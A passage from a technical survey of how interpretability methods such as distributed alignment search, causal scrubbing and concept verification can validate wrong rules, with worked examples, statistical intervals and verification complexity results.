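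In the other experiment, Llama-3.1-8B completed sentences about cities, and the aim was to isolate the language people speak in a city from its country, continent and time zone. DAS was trained to change the language and leave the other facts alone, but it reached an IIA of only 14.3% on new pairs. About 10% of the pairs had a link. Sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remainder had a very low IIA. Li and colleagues conclude that the aligned coordinates separate a few major languages but don't represent language in general.

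The buckets don't support a conclusion that strong. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so coordinates with no effect would also score close to 100% within that bucket. They would produce the same overall pattern, with the most common languages forming the largest buckets. Deciding whether the coordinates have an effect requires reporting how often a swap between cities with different languages changed the answer as predicted.

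The method also discards every input that the model gets wrong. This is fine for studying how a model solves a task, but an investigator who wants a rule that predicts the model's mistakes has to keep those inputs.

### Causal scrubbing

Most interchange tests swap one variable and check for a predicted change. Causal scrubbing makes many replacements at once, all of which should leave the network's behaviour as it was. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis names the parts of the network that matter, the variable each one carries and how the variables depend on each other. The procedure works backwards from the output:

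- If the hypothesis says that a part carries a variable, replace its activations with those from a randomly chosen input that has the same value of the variable.
- If the hypothesis says that a part doesn't matter, replace its activations with those from any random input.
- Repeat this for the parts that feed into each part that matters, back to the input.

Suppose a network follows the kitchen rule and has one site for "oven AND sink" and another for "fridge". Someone proposes that these sites carry "oven OR fridge" and "sink OR fridge". For a photograph with only a sink, "oven OR fridge" is 0, so the first site may take its activations from any photograph with neither an oven nor a fridge. "Oven AND sink" is 0 in all of those photographs, so the first site's value doesn't change. "Sink OR fridge" is 1, so the second site may take its activations from any photograph with a sink or a fridge.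 Six combinations of the three objects meet that condition, and four of them include a fridge. If all combinations are equally common, the network changes its answer from "not kitchen" to "kitchen" in two thirds of the scrubbed runs. Under the correct hypothesis, the answer would never change.

Redwood Research replaces a part's activations with those from other inputs because the common alternatives, setting them to zero or to their average, can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. That alone might make the network fail. Activations from a random input stay in their usual range but are unrelated to the current input.

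The score compares the network's average loss before and after scrubbing. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. A common form of the score is

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

where L_shuffled is the loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. If the original loss is 0.20, the scrubbed loss 0.35 and the shuffled loss 1.20, the hypothesis recovers 0.85/1.00 = 85% of the loss. The score isn't a true proportion, since it can be negative or exceed 100%.

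Unlike IIA, this score reflects changes in probability that don't alter the answer. But it compares averages, so a hypothesis can score well if scrubbing makes the network worse on some inputs and better on others. It also depends on the correct answers, whereas a test of fidelity needs only the network's own answers. An investigator can avoid both problems by recording whether scrubbing changed the network's decision on each input.

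A broad hypothesis is easier to satisfy because it permits fewer replacements. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific step by step while watching the score. For the kitchen rule, one could first claim that the last layers depend only on the three objects, then add that they depend on the oven and the sink only through "oven AND sink". A sharp drop in the score after adding the second claim would count against the conjunction.

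### Unit tests for concepts

An investigator can also try to erase a concept instead of replacing it with its value from another input. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) did this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* to test whether networks build a whole concept from its parts. They generated simple images in 18 classes, each defined by a conjunction of three concepts: a layout, a shape and a type of outline. The invented class "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges.

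They ran four tests on five image networks, three of them pretrained on other images:

| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | the predicted class follows the visible concepts when one of them changes | passed, with about 98% correct |
| Token of a type | a probe for "horizontal" trained on some classes also works on others | largely passed |
| Modular | after "layout" is erased, probes can no longer detect it but still detect shape and outline | largely passed |
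| Causal | after "layout" is erased, the classifier can no longer tell layouts apart | failed by all five networks |

The successes depended on the training data. When each class usually came in its own colour during training, all the networks did worse on images where a class appeared in a different colour. Probes trained with only one class per concept were about 75% accurate on new classes, and those trained on more classes did better.

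The failed causal test is the most important result for judging whether the network follows a logical rule. After layout was erased, the probes could no longer detect it, but the classifier still distinguished a "dax" from the class that differs from it only in layout. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the classifier used a different part of the activations than the probes did. For instance, the network might represent the whole class directly, as well as its parts.

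The researchers acknowledge that the erasing method may also be at fault. It finds a direction in the activations that separates the layouts and removes the variation along it. The reported results come from erasing a single direction, so information about layout could have remained in others. When the researchers removed more directions, the classifier got worse at every concept, including those they had meant to keep.

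Lovering and Pavlick also examined how the concepts develop from layer to layer. If the network builds "dax" from its parts, it should recognise the parts first, and its mistakes about the whole should follow from mistakes about the parts. The network did recognise the parts first, and the overall error rates were close to what combining the probes would give. But on individual images, the probes and a classifier for the whole class made different mistakes in most networks until the final layer. This result was also inconclusive, because a probe and a classifier that both perform near chance will disagree even if they depend on the same weak signal. Lovering and Pavlick therefore neither found a direct causal link between the parts and the whole nor ruled one out.

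An interchange intervention would test the same networks more strictly. Replacing the internal value "horizontal" with "vertical" should turn a "dax" into one particular other class, and a random change would be far less likely to produce that class than to disrupt the answer. Li and colleagues came closer to this in a toy experiment, where they found separate sites for a part and for the conjunction that contains it, though in a model trained only on that formula.

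## How a wrong rule can pass an internal test

Distributed alignment search trains an alignment map until swapping part of a network's state produces the outputs that a rule predicts. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may then mean that the network computes the rule's intermediate variable, or that the map has learned to compute the variable itself and push the network towards the predicted answer.

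### What a flexible map can do

Suppose a classifier follows the kitchen rule, and an investigator tests the equivalent formula "(oven OR fridge) AND (sink OR fridge)". The base photograph shows only a sink, and the source shows only a fridge. After a swap of "oven OR fridge", the formula predicts "kitchen". A map of unlimited complexity can bring this about in four steps:

1. Each photograph produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can recognise the photograph and work out "oven OR fridge" for it.
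2. The map puts that value in one coordinate and everything else about the photograph in the others.
3. The swap combines "oven OR fridge is true" with the rest of the sink photograph. No ordinary photograph gives this combination.
4. The map can therefore translate it back into any unused activations, and it chooses some that make the network return "kitchen".

The network never computed "oven OR fridge". It only supplied activations that identify the photograph and later layers that turn some activations into "kitchen".

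Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a map with a perfect IIA always exists under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the rule's variables in the order in which the rule computes them.
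- The network solves the task.

They also show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

The last assumption limits the theorem to rules that agree with the network's answers on ordinary inputs, because without a swap the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its ordinary answer. The theorem still covers every formula with the same truth table as the network's behaviour, and only an internal test could tell these formulas apart.

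The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the map, or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map as a form of extreme overfitting, so they ran experiments to see what training finds in practice.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest used the neurons as they were, the second was linear, and the third was a small reversible neural network, which can represent non-linear relationships.

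The first experiment repeated an earlier one in which a three-layer network decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for "the first pair matches" fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variable was hard to reach there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even on a network with random weights.

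The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% on untrained models of every size.

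Untrained models can't complete these sentences, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption. The map probably succeeded because a swap alters the activations even when the variable has the same value in both sentences, so the map could insert an answer at every swap.

The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before that step, so its score was no evidence of what the model had learned. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. This favours linear maps, but their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

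These maps also worked on test sentences that were not in the training data. They failed only when test sentences used names that never appeared in training. A randomly chosen test set would therefore not have exposed the problem.

One wrong hypothesis, the algorithm that carries forward the identity of the first object, did fail. It stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although that identity seems to be present in the activations. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear map was too small to align it.

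The non-linear representation dilemma is the choice between linear maps, which can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, and unrestricted maps, which can make any rule fit. There is growing evidence that some networks do store variables non-linearly. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and did not settle it.

### Parasite features

Restricting the search to linear maps prevents the maps from performing arbitrary calculations. However, a linear map can still create a false match by connecting two things that the network keeps separate, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows.

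One example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so it continues "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The example then adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. The false rule is that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one.

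The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this rule can pass. Let *g* be the value of the gender neuron, and let *n* be the activation along a direction that controls the verb. The model writes "are" if *n* is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have *n* = −0.5 because their subjects are singular, but *g* is −1 for the first and 1 for the second.

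The map uses the direction halfway between the two. The coordinate along it is (*g* + *n*)/√2, which is −1.06 for the man and 0.35 for the woman. Replacing the man's coordinate with the woman's adds 1 to both *g* and *n*. The new state has *g* = 0 and *n* = 0.5, so the model writes "are". Swapping in the other direction makes *n* = −1.5, and the model writes "is". The false rule predicts both results. The gender neuron still has no effect on the verb, but because the map combines the two neurons, the difference in *g* determines whether the swap raises or lowers *n*.

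#### When a linear map can do this

Suppose the swap changes *n* by *k* times the difference in *g*. Two conditions then have to hold:

- For subjects of different genders, the change must be large enough to alter the verb. If the genders differ by at least *D*, and a state has to move by up to *A*, then *k* must be greater than *A*/*D*.
- For subjects of the same gender, the change must be too small to alter the verb. If their values of *g* differ by at most *S*, and every state is at least *G* from the boundary, then *k* must be less than *G*/*S*.

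A suitable *k* exists whenever *A*/*D* is less than *G*/*S*. In the example, *A* and *G* are both 0.5, and *D* is 2. If *S* is 0.2, any *k* between 0.25 and 2.5 works. Networks often group their activations by input features, so Sutter and colleagues expect conditions like these to be common.

A rotation reads the difference and writes the change along the same direction, so in this example *k* can't exceed 0.5, which is still enough. A general linear map can read along one direction and write along another, and can make *k* as large as necessary. Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps can find parasite features under similar conditions, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

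#### Gender and verb number

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then linearly transforms two of the coordinates. For the gender rule, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. They measured how much a swap raised the odds of the verb that the false rule predicts.

In Pythia-1B, the new map moved the verb towards the prediction more strongly than a rotation did. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds by about 17 in the best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation, and outperformed the rotation in 26 of 28 layers. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so a plain rotation may have found a parasite feature there. By comparison, a map for real agreement between subject and verb multiplied the odds by about 74.

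The gender rule fails on ordinary sentences, so nobody would accept it in practice. For example, the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter", where the rule predicts "are". The result is still a warning about rules that do match ordinary outputs.

#### Carrying the one

One such rule concerns two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of these sums correctly, and a hypothesis in a published benchmark for interpretability methods is that the model computes a carry. Adding the final digits produces a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the carry in the first sum with the one from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

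Earlier researchers had failed to align the carry using a rotation. A slightly more flexible map succeeded on sums outside its training data, most clearly in layer 20. However, three further results suggest that the map had picked out a parasite feature.

Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. For every number from 1 to 9, swapping the "carry" changed the answer by that number in at least 96.6% of cases. No correct method of addition has a carry that adds 3, so success in changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry at this site.

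Second, they moved the model's state around the plane formed by the two transformed coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but moving the state along that diagonal did not change the answer, while moving it along the perpendicular one did. When they ran the same test on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

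Third, they removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model had depended on this plane for its carry, accuracy should have fallen much further, because 45 of the 100 pairs of final digits require a carry. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than that variation, so the plane may contribute slightly. Models can also compensate for parts that researchers remove. None of this rules out a real carry somewhere else, perhaps in a non-linear form.

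### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov and colleagues described a closely related problem in 2024, which they called an "interpretability illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, the illusion involves two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, while the other can change the output but is normally inactive. Swapping activations along a direction between the two gives the predicted result. Makelov and colleagues considered such an alignment unfaithful because it relies on activations that later layers ignore.

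Wu and colleagues replied that relying on ignored activations does not by itself make an alignment wrong. A variable that the network uses can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. For example, a network might write the subject's grammatical number into two neurons, although later layers read only one. The direction that encodes number then involves both neurons, so swapping along it also changes the ignored neuron, even though the network does use the variable.

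An investigator can distinguish this case from the inert gender neuron by swapping only the part that later layers read. With the two neurons, the verb still changes, because the neuron that later layers read has different values for singular and plural subjects. In the gender example, *n* is −0.5 for both sentences, so swapping it alone changes nothing.

Parasite features are a broader category, because the direction that separates the inputs may have a real use elsewhere in the network. Sutter and colleagues define them as combinations of "causally independent" directions, but concede that this independence is hard to define. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry and the tens digit are related, since written addition uses the carry to work out the tens digit. The case against the carry therefore depends on the three further results, not the definition.

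### Several algorithms for one network

Even without a misleading map, a high score may not identify a single algorithm. A 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, cited in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), found that one algorithm can match many circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour) and one circuit can match many algorithms. Researchers call this non-identifiability.

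Suppose a variant of the digit-adding network stores *x*, *y* and *z* in separate neurons and adds all three at once. One hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y*. If we swap the neurons for *x* and *y* together, the output is the source's *x* + *y* plus the base's *z*, as predicted. Another hypothesis is that it first computes *y* + *z*, and swapping those two neurons also gives the predicted output every time. Both hypotheses have an IIA of 100%, but the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

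IIA alone does not reveal this, but searching the site for the separate numbers would, as in the earlier experiment with pairs of words.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) traces this limitation to the definition of IIA, which uses only the output that the rule predicts after a swap. IIA doesn't check the rule's variables, how they combine or the order in which the rule computes them. Two hypotheses that predict the same output for every swap therefore get the same score on any network with the same alignment map.

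In their own method, the investigator specifies only the possible answers and which of them should result from a swap, without writing an algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the possible answers are the four labels, and a swap should give the base the source's answer position. On a standard benchmark, this method found alignments about as good as the usual method's, with the same amount of data and training. The usual method's score therefore can't be evidence for details of the algorithm that weren't used to calculate it.

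### Testing the metrics on systems with known answers

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, including a gas, logic circuits, an early computer processor and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they paired the low-level simulation with a correct high-level description and with deliberately wrong ones. Only metrics based on interventions reliably separated the correct descriptions from the wrong ones.

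They then planted six subtler errors, which either left ordinary outputs unchanged or appeared only after particular interventions. They counted a metric as detecting an error if its scores for the correct and wrong descriptions differed significantly over 100 runs.

| Metric | Planted errors it detected |
|---|---|
| Measures of output agreement, input sensitivity or information content | no consistent detection |
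| IIA | 2 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, without disturbing unmapped parts | 4 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, with unmapped parts disturbed | 6 of 6 |

Méloux and colleagues introduce a new metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which averages the difference between the high-level description and the simulated system over many random interventions. IIA checks only outputs, but CAE can also compare intermediate variables. It can also add noise to parts of the system that the description treats as irrelevant.

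The last two detections came from disturbing those parts. Suppose an investigator has found sites for "oven AND sink" and "fridge", but a third group of neurons responds to cupboards and can also change the answer. Swaps at the two sites may still give the predicted outputs for every pair tested, particularly if all the test photographs have cupboards. Disturbing the third group would reveal its influence.

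Méloux and colleagues designed both the metric and the six errors, so a test on errors planted by someone else would be more convincing. They also acknowledge that CAE can't rule out a contrived map. It tests the alignment it is given, and they used simple, handmade maps.

### Controls

Each of these controls either repeats the test under conditions where the right result is known in advance or checks for a failure that the original test could not detect.

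| Control | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on an untrained network | a map that produces the match without any help from training | a parasite feature that depends on directions the network learned in training |
| Search for a deliberately false rule | a map that can connect almost any feature to the output | a false match for the real rule, if the false rule is harder to fit |
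| Test on a new kind of input | a map that has memorised its training inputs | a parasite feature based on a general category |
| Restrict the map and compare the results | a match that depends on a complex map | a parasite feature within reach of a rotation |
| Disturb the parts that the rule calls irrelevant | influences that the rule leaves out | a contrived map for the parts it includes |
| Use networks built to follow a known rule | a procedure that accepts wrong rules or rejects the right one | problems that occur only in trained networks |

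The investigator should test the false rule with everything else kept the same, including the layers, the type of map and the number of training runs. In the kitchen example, they could replace "oven AND sink" with a concept that is equally common but has no apparent influence on the decision, such as "contains a window". The false rule then predicts "kitchen" after a swap if the source has a window or the base has a fridge. Because the two concepts are equally common, about the same number of swaps change the predicted answer under each rule. If "window" scores nearly as well as "oven AND sink", the high score for "oven AND sink" is not evidence for the proposed rule.

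Testing on new inputs revealed which maps depended on familiar names, but it did not reveal a parasite feature in a test of sentiment. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and trained a map to associate entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative. Although all the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences were new, swapping the subject's category still multiplied the odds of the false rule's answer by about 37. The map did not need to memorise particular words because the model already distinguishes food from entertainment in general.

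Restricting the map and disturbing irrelevant parts can also make a correct rule look wrong. A linear map may fail because the network stores the variable non-linearly. In one of the six planted-error experiments by Méloux and colleagues, adding random noise to unmapped parts worsened the correct description's score. Replacing those parts' activations with activations from other real inputs, as in causal scrubbing, disturbs them more gently.

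Researchers can test the whole procedure on networks built to follow a known rule. Sun and Toneva hard-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, with different weights and designs but the same method. They used these networks to test a measure that compares the activations of different models. The measure averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

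The same networks could test an alignment search. A sound search should find the sorting steps in the networks that sort but not in those that count. This is a minimum requirement, because a hard-coded network probably stores its variables more neatly than a trained one.

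## How many tests are enough, and when a rule can be proved

Agreement on 20 tests is weaker evidence than the same rate of agreement on 2,000. Statistics can show how far a score might be off because the sample was small. Only a proof covers inputs that nobody tested, and proofs are hard to get for rules about concepts.

### What three samples support

The Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from yes/no results, is

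(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If many investigators drew their own samples and used this formula, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

This formula gives the intervals in the earlier lone-oven example. For 14 "kitchen" answers in 20 photographs, the interval of 0.48 to 0.85 includes one half, so the row stays undecided. For 142 in 200, the interval of 0.64 to 0.77 is entirely above one half, so we can conclude that "kitchen" is the more common answer. Ten times as many images made the interval only about three times narrower.

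A different calculation applies when the rule and the network agree on every test. If the true disagreement rate is d, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent tests is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. After 300 tests with no disagreement, an investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

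Each of these results holds only for the distribution the investigator sampled. If lone ovens make up 2% of ordinary photographs, 300 random photographs will contain about six of them. Even if the network agrees with the rule on all six, its disagreement rate on lone ovens could still be as high as 39%.

The same caution applies to the result of 142 out of 200. Suppose again that half of those images were edited kitchens, for which the network returned "kitchen" 95% of the time, and half were other rooms, for which it returned "kitchen" 47% of the time. If one in five images were an edited kitchen instead, the expected rate would be 57%, well below the interval of 64% to 77%.

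### Stopping early and reusing photographs

The calculations above assume that the investigator chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose that a rule agrees with the network 80% of the time, and that the investigator tests it in batches of ten and stops as soon as the running score reaches 90%. The chance of reaching 90% within three batches is 42%, compared with a 12% chance of scoring 90% or more if the investigator runs all 30 tests before looking. Computing a 95% interval after every batch doesn't solve the problem, because each new interval is another chance to miss the true rate.

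A second error, in internal tests, is to count swaps that share photographs as independent tests. Twenty photographs give 380 ordered pairs of different photographs, and so 380 swaps. Suppose one photograph has an unusual internal state, so that every swap involving it fails. It is the base in 19 pairs and the source in another 19, so 342 swaps succeed and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90%. Treating the swaps as independent gives an interval of 87% to 93%, even though all 38 failures come from one photograph.

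But the sample contains only 20 photographs, one of them odd. That is compatible with about 1% to 24% of all photographs being odd. A swap succeeds only if neither photograph is odd, so the IIA for new pairs could be anywhere from 58% to 98%. The investigator can avoid this error by drawing two new photographs for every swap, or by calculating the uncertainty from the number of photographs. The same precautions apply to several edited versions of one kitchen.

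### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method for investigators who want to watch the results as they arrive. It starts by making them state what they are estimating:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here X is an input, I is an intervention such as a swap, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. D is the distribution of inputs, and Π is the distribution of interventions. If Y is 1 when the outputs disagree and 0 otherwise, the IIA is 1 − θ. Changing how often each kind of swap occurs changes θ, even if the network and the rule stay the same.

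#### Valid intervals at every look

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing θ at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each test, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses θ. The investigator can therefore stop testing at any time, for any reason.

The simpler of two constructions divides the 5% among all possible looks. After test n, the interval may miss with probability δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²). These probabilities sum to 5% over all n, so the total never exceeds 5%, however long testing continues. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the average. For 142 of 200, it runs from 0.52 to 0.90, which still decides the row, but only narrowly. The interval for a fixed sample runs from 0.64 to 0.77.

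The second construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score B multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a stake the gambler chooses using earlier results. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method rules out every m for which the capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

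Suppose the investigator wants to show that agreement exceeds 90%. Asiaee limits the stake to one half, so each agreement multiplies the capital for m = 0.9 by at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The capital then needs at least 62 agreements in a row to reach 20. With a fixed sample, 29 would be enough, so being free to check the results as they come in and keep testing roughly doubles the number needed in this case.

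#### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

An investigator who finds failures will usually want to run more tests like them, but a plain average would then exaggerate the failure rate. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the scores. The investigator draws a share α of the interventions from any distribution they like, updating it after each test, and draws the rest from Π. They then multiply each score by the ratio of the intervention's probability under Π to its probability under the mixture of the two distributions.

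Suppose Π swaps "oven AND sink" in half of the tests, where 20% fail, and "fridge" in the other half, where none fail. The true failure rate is then 10%. If α = 0.3 and all the extra tests swap "oven AND sink", those swaps make up 65% of the tests, and the plain average is 13%. Weighting each "oven AND sink" score by 0.5/0.65 corrects the average to 10%. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps any single result from having too much influence on the estimate.

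#### Results

Asiaee first tested a handwritten-digit classifier in simplified versions that kept only some of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 Small, on sentences that the model should complete with a particular name. Each circuit was scored by restoring its activations in a corrupted sentence and measuring what share of the model's normal preference for that name returned.

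| Claim, at 95% confidence | Estimate | Tests with betting | Tests with Hoeffding intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit classifier with the 256 most variable units, at least 0.90 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| the same classifier, at least 0.95 | 0.990 | 252 | 6,888 |
| GPT-2 circuit of 13 heads, at least 0.90 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 |
| the same circuit, at least 0.95 | 0.972 | 357 | more than 2,000 |

The digit figures come from swaps in which each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced. At 50%, the same simplified classifier scored only 0.689, and none of the simplified versions could be shown to reach 0.90. Reported scores would be almost impossible to interpret without the swap probability.

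Asiaee says betting needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests, but the comparison is with Hoeffding intervals, which are very cautious. Those intervals contained the true value in all 500 simulated runs of each setting. Investigators who already use exact intervals with a fixed sample size would save far fewer tests by switching to betting.

Choosing tests adaptively did not clearly reduce the number needed either. Showing that a poor explanation scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random swaps and 118 with swaps directed at earlier failures. Showing that a good one scored above 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 respectively. With only five runs of each, the difference between 88 and 118 could be due to chance.

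Investigators who compare several rules need a further correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% by the number of rules. For the kitchen rule and its eight closest rivals, the capital would have to reach 180 instead of 20, which takes at least 107 agreements in a row instead of 62. Neither the test nor the correction protects against a misleading alignment map. The test would certify a parasite feature that passes 99% of swaps as easily as a real variable, and Asiaee says that the method does not address whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

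### Proving a rule for every input in a region

Verifying a rule means showing that no input in a stated region breaks it, whereas sampling tests only some of those inputs. For example, the small network for "p AND q" from the section on internal tests returns "true" if 0.5p + 0.55q is greater than 1. If p and q can each take any value from 0.96 to 1, the sum is smallest when both are 0.96. It is then 1.008, so the network returns "true" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the region starts at 0.95 instead, the smallest sum is 0.9975, so the input where both are 0.95 is a counterexample.

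Larger networks commonly use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a given pattern of positive units, the whole network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly decide whether any input with that pattern breaks a linear rule. But the number of patterns to check can double with every unit.

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) works out how hard it is in general to check such rules. Each rule has the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the output of the network N. Wurm asks whether a given network obeys a rule, whether a set of rules is consistent (some network could obey them all) and whether the set is exhaustive (it allows at most one output for each input).

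| Type of rule | Condition on the input | Does it hold for a ReLU network? | Is a set consistent? | Is a set exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | ranges for single inputs, joined by AND, OR and NOT | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Oblique | limits on weighted sums of inputs, joined in the same way | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| M of N | at least, at most or exactly m of n such conditions | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
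| Monotonicity | one input is at least as large as another in stated respects | co-NP-complete | always | never |

A problem is in co-NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer. Here the evidence is a description of a counterexample, including which units are positive. A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in co-NP, and co-NP-complete if it is also in co-NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

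Wurm proves the hardness by turning a logical formula into a ReLU network that outputs 1 for any input that satisfies the formula and less than 1 for every other input. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no input satisfies the formula. A fast way to check rules would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

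The only table entries that are easy to decide are uninformative. A network with a constant output obeys every monotonicity rule, so any set of these rules is consistent and no set is exhaustive. Wurm also shows that the other kinds of rule are always consistent if gaps separate their input regions and each rule allows at least one output.

A further theorem shows that a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can describe a ReLU network only if the network's output is constant. Otherwise, one could alter the network slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, so a rule can still determine whether the score for "kitchen" is above one half without determining the exact score.

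These results describe the worst case, and some useful cases are easy. Some networks, such as those of Barbiero and colleagues, take yes/no concepts as input. If there are three concepts, running the network on all eight combinations proves or refutes the kitchen rule. Ten concepts need 1,024 runs, and 30 need about a billion. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun had tried to prove rules of this kind decades earlier.

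### Why concepts make proof harder

A verifier needs an exact condition on the input. "The first pixel is brighter than 0.5" is exact, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain an oven. The usual substitute is a detector, so the statement to prove becomes "whenever the detectors report an oven and a sink, the network returns *kitchen*". If the oven detector also responds to washing machines, the proof is still valid, but it also covers utility rooms, and it doesn't cover ovens that the detector misses.

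Choosing the region of inputs to verify is also difficult. Most arrays of pixels are noise, and a rule that fails only on noise may still be good enough for photographs. But there is no known mathematical description of the set of realistic photographs, so the verifier has to use a region that also includes other inputs.

Using a separate network as the detector also creates a practical problem, because the standard file formats for verification describe one network at a time and can't express a property that involves several (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) define a more expressive language for such queries and give it a precise meaning, which the first version of VNN-LIB lacked.

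#### Verification with a vision-language model

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, made the problem small enough to solve. They tested a ResNet18 that sorts images into ten classes such as "truck" and "car", with 18 labelled concepts. The method works as follows:

1. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" into vectors. The average of these vectors represents the concept "metallic".
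2. A linear map, fitted on training images, converts the ResNet's last internal activations into CLIP's format. The strength of a concept is the similarity between the converted activations and the concept's vector.
3. The investigator writes a specification, such as "if the network returns *truck*, *rectangular* is stronger than *patterned*".
4. A solver looks for activations, within a chosen region, that give "truck" while "patterned" is at least as strong as "rectangular". If there are none, the specification holds throughout the region.

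The calculation uses only the final layer and the linear map. It doesn't need the millions of weights in the earlier layers because the region consists of activations, not images. The final layer is also linear, and comparing two concepts cancels the one non-linear term in the similarity, so each check took a few seconds at most.

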